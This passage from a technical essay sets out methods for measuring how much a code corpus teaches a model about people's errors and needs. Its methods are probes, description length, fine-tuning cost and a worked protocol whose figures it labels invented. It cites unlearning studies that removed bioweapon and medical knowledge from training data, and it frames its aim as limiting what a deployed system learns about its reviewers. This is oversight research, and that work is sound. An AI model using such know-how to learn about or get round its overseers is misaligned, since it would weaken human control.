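A classifier trained to tell the two corpora apart can rely on superficial differences, such as a lack of error messages in the generated programs. Comparing how well the two trained models predict people also avoids this problem, because such a difference helps a model only if it is informative about what people do.

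Code written by language models is a convenient but imperfect alternative, because the models learned from people. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that bugs are widespread in such code. It attributes some of them to errors in the human code the models learned from, and others to the models' own limitations, such as inventing functions that don't exist. It also cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, in which the hardest bugs to diagnose included misunderstandings and forgotten edge cases, which resemble human developers' mistakes.

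Using AI-written code as the contrast would therefore hide some of what the measurement is meant to find. Suppose the faulty midpoint formula appears in 90% of binary search implementations written by people, 70% of those written by language models and 10% of those found by automated program search. The difference between human code and code found by program search is 80 percentage points, but the difference between human and AI-written code is only 20.

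AI-written code could still serve as an intermediate case. If a habit is common in human code but rare in AI-written code, it has probably not passed from people to models. If it is common in both, it may have been passed on or have another cause, and only a comparison with code produced without human training data can help decide which.

### Information that a model can use

Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could learn, but a real model has limited time and computing power. If someone encrypts a corpus and destroys the key, all the information may still be there, yet no practical model can use it. Researchers can allow for this by limiting the predictors they consider. Let V be a set of predictors, such as all neural networks up to a certain size. The usable information that X provides about U is

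I_V(X→U) = H_V(U) − H_V(U|X),

where H_V(U) is the average number of bits that the best predictor in V needs to predict U without seeing X, and H_V(U|X) is the number it needs when it does see X.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies a similar idea to training data as a whole. It defines "epiplexity" as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A corpus can be compressed into two parts, a model of its regularities and whatever the model can't predict. Among the models that the observer has enough computing power to run, epiplexity is the size of the one that makes the total length of both parts shortest. A habit that recurs throughout the corpus becomes part of the model, whereas a random number in a comment adds to the unpredictable part.

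Epiplexity by itself can't measure human information, because it also counts regularities in the programming language and in the mathematics of the problems. But it does show why the observer's abilities matter. The data-processing inequality guarantees that canonicalization can't add mutual information about people, but this guarantee doesn't extend to usable information. For example, removing differences in names and layout might make a shared error easier for a small model to learn.

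Researchers can test what a trained model has learned with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. For example, a probe might receive the activity produced by a programming task and predict whether more than a quarter of people will get the task wrong. If the probe succeeds on new tasks, the information was available inside the model.

A powerful probe may learn the answer from its own training examples instead of finding it in the model. One way to account for this is to measure description length:

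1. Divide the tasks into batches. Record the answers for the first batch at 1 bit each, which is the cost of a yes-or-no answer without any prediction.
2. Train the probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the answers for the next one. The better the predictions, the fewer bits the answers take.
3. Add the new batch to the training data and repeat until all the answers are recorded.

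A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well will need more bits in total. If 1,000 answers take 700 bits with the activity of a model trained on human code and 900 bits with the control model's, the human corpus has saved 200 bits. The comparison with the control matters here too, because a probe can do well using only information about which tasks are complicated. A probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it when it writes code.

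### The cost of learning the rest

A model with little initial knowledge of people may still learn about them quickly. Researchers who remove dangerous knowledge from training data measure this by training the finished model further on the missing subject (fine-tuning) and counting how much text it needs to reach a set level of performance.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities, but could still use the missing information when given it, for example through a search tool.

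The equivalent for a human model would be to fine-tune on records of people's answers and count how many records it takes to match a model trained on the raw corpus. The count gives some indication of how long a developer's precautions will last once the system starts working with people. A system can also use new information without further training, as the models with a search tool did, so the test should include a version in which the model only receives a few examples of a reviewer's past decisions.

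How much text a model needs to learn removed knowledge depends on the training method as well as the corpus. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the 20% of the training text that was most medical. A model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on the remaining text, needed 0.10 million tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as a model trained on all the text. A second model was trained on the same filtered corpus, but with regular extra steps that made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. It needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. Researchers comparing corpora therefore have to keep the training method fixed.

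Researchers also have to choose the target carefully. Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million tokens and O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million differ so much partly because the first study measured how well models predict medical text in general, while the second tested specific knowledge. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles quickly. Similarly, a model might need only a few answers to learn that people make mistakes on 10% of tasks, but many more to learn which tasks those are.

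### A worked protocol

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 200,000 short programs by 1,000 authors, half from each of two regions, and makes three altered versions of the corpus. In the first, the developer canonicalizes the code, and in the second, the developer repairs every bug that tests and reviewers can find. In the third, the developer changes the mix of problems by sorting the programs into 50 kinds of problem and resampling them so that each kind makes up 2% of the corpus.

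The developer trains five models on each version, with different random starting points, and five more on a contrast corpus of search-generated programs. The control models are about as good at solving new problems as the others. The developer then runs four tests:

- **Authors.** An attribution method, trained on the same version of the corpus, names the author of a new program. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.
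- **Region.** A classifier infers the region of authors who are not in its training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.
- **Errors.** The models predict who makes a particular mistake when 100 new people attempt 500 new tasks. The score is the gain over the control models in bits per answer. The developer also calculates it after giving both sets of models the failure rates of non-human solvers, which removes most of the effect of difficulty.
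- **Needs.** The models predict which of two kinds of program a person used more often in the past month. The score is again the gain in bits per answer.

| Version | Author named | Region inferred | Gain on errors | Gain on errors, difficulty known | Gain on needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 60% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Canonicalized | 15% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Bugs repaired | 59% | 75% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
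| Problems resampled | 58% | 66% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The five models trained on each version of the corpus differ from one another by about 0.01 bits, so a difference of that size between versions is not meaningful. Canonicalizing the corpus cuts attribution accuracy from 60% to 15%, so a developer going by attribution scores would choose that version. But models trained on it predict people's errors and needs as well as models trained on the original corpus.

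Repairing bugs has the opposite effect. It removes most of the information about errors but leaves authors as easy to identify as before. When the models are given the difficulty of each task, the gain drops from 0.14 to 0.03 bits. The remaining gain could come from bugs that nobody found, or from comments and checks that warn of common mistakes. A comment such as "avoid overflow here" shows that programmers sometimes forget to do so.

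Resampling makes every kind of problem equally common, which removes most of what the corpus reveals about people's needs. A little remains because the problems are still ones that people have. For example, the alarm clock programs still show that people need to wake up at set times, but their share of the corpus no longer indicates how many people do. The region also becomes harder to infer, which suggests that some of the evidence for it came from the choice of problem rather than from style.

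The developer might combine all three changes, but would have to rerun the tests on the result. Resampling can repeat rare programs many times, which makes any errors that the repairs missed in those programs more common. The developer would also measure the model's programming ability, because training on an artificial mix of problems may make the model less useful.

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the models on people's answers. The models trained on repaired code need 2,000 answers to match those trained on raw code, and the control models need 20,000. If the finished system receives 2,000 review decisions in its first month, repairing the corpus delays this part of its model of people by about a month.

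### When a test finds nothing

If the gain on errors had been zero, the corpus might have contained no usable information about human error, or the test might have been too weak to find it. The test could have been too weak because the tasks didn't involve the mistakes in the corpus, the formula for converting the model's probabilities into predictions was too simple, or there were too few tasks. With 400 tasks, a measured κ of 0 is compatible with a true value of about 0.1, which would mean that the model's result matches a person's on one task in ten for reasons other than chance.

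The developer can measure the test's sensitivity by planting a known regularity. For example, they could take the search-generated programs, delete the final blank line from 42% of those that should print one, train a model on the result, and run the same test with people who have the same habit. They could then repeat this at 10% and 2%. If the test detects the habit at 10% but not at 2%, a null result on the real corpus can rule out similar habits only if they occur in about 10% or more of the relevant programs. A planted error may be easier to learn than a natural one because it looks the same every time, so this method may overestimate the test's sensitivity.

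A null result also applies only to observers like the one in the test. The developer should try stronger probes and fine-tuning, and repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. If the gain is 0.00 bits for a small model, 0.02 for one ten times larger and 0.05 for one a hundred times larger, the zero reflects the small model's limits. If the gain stays near zero at every size, while the same models detect the planted habits, the developer has some evidence that the corpus teaches little about the errors in the test, but no evidence about errors left out of it.
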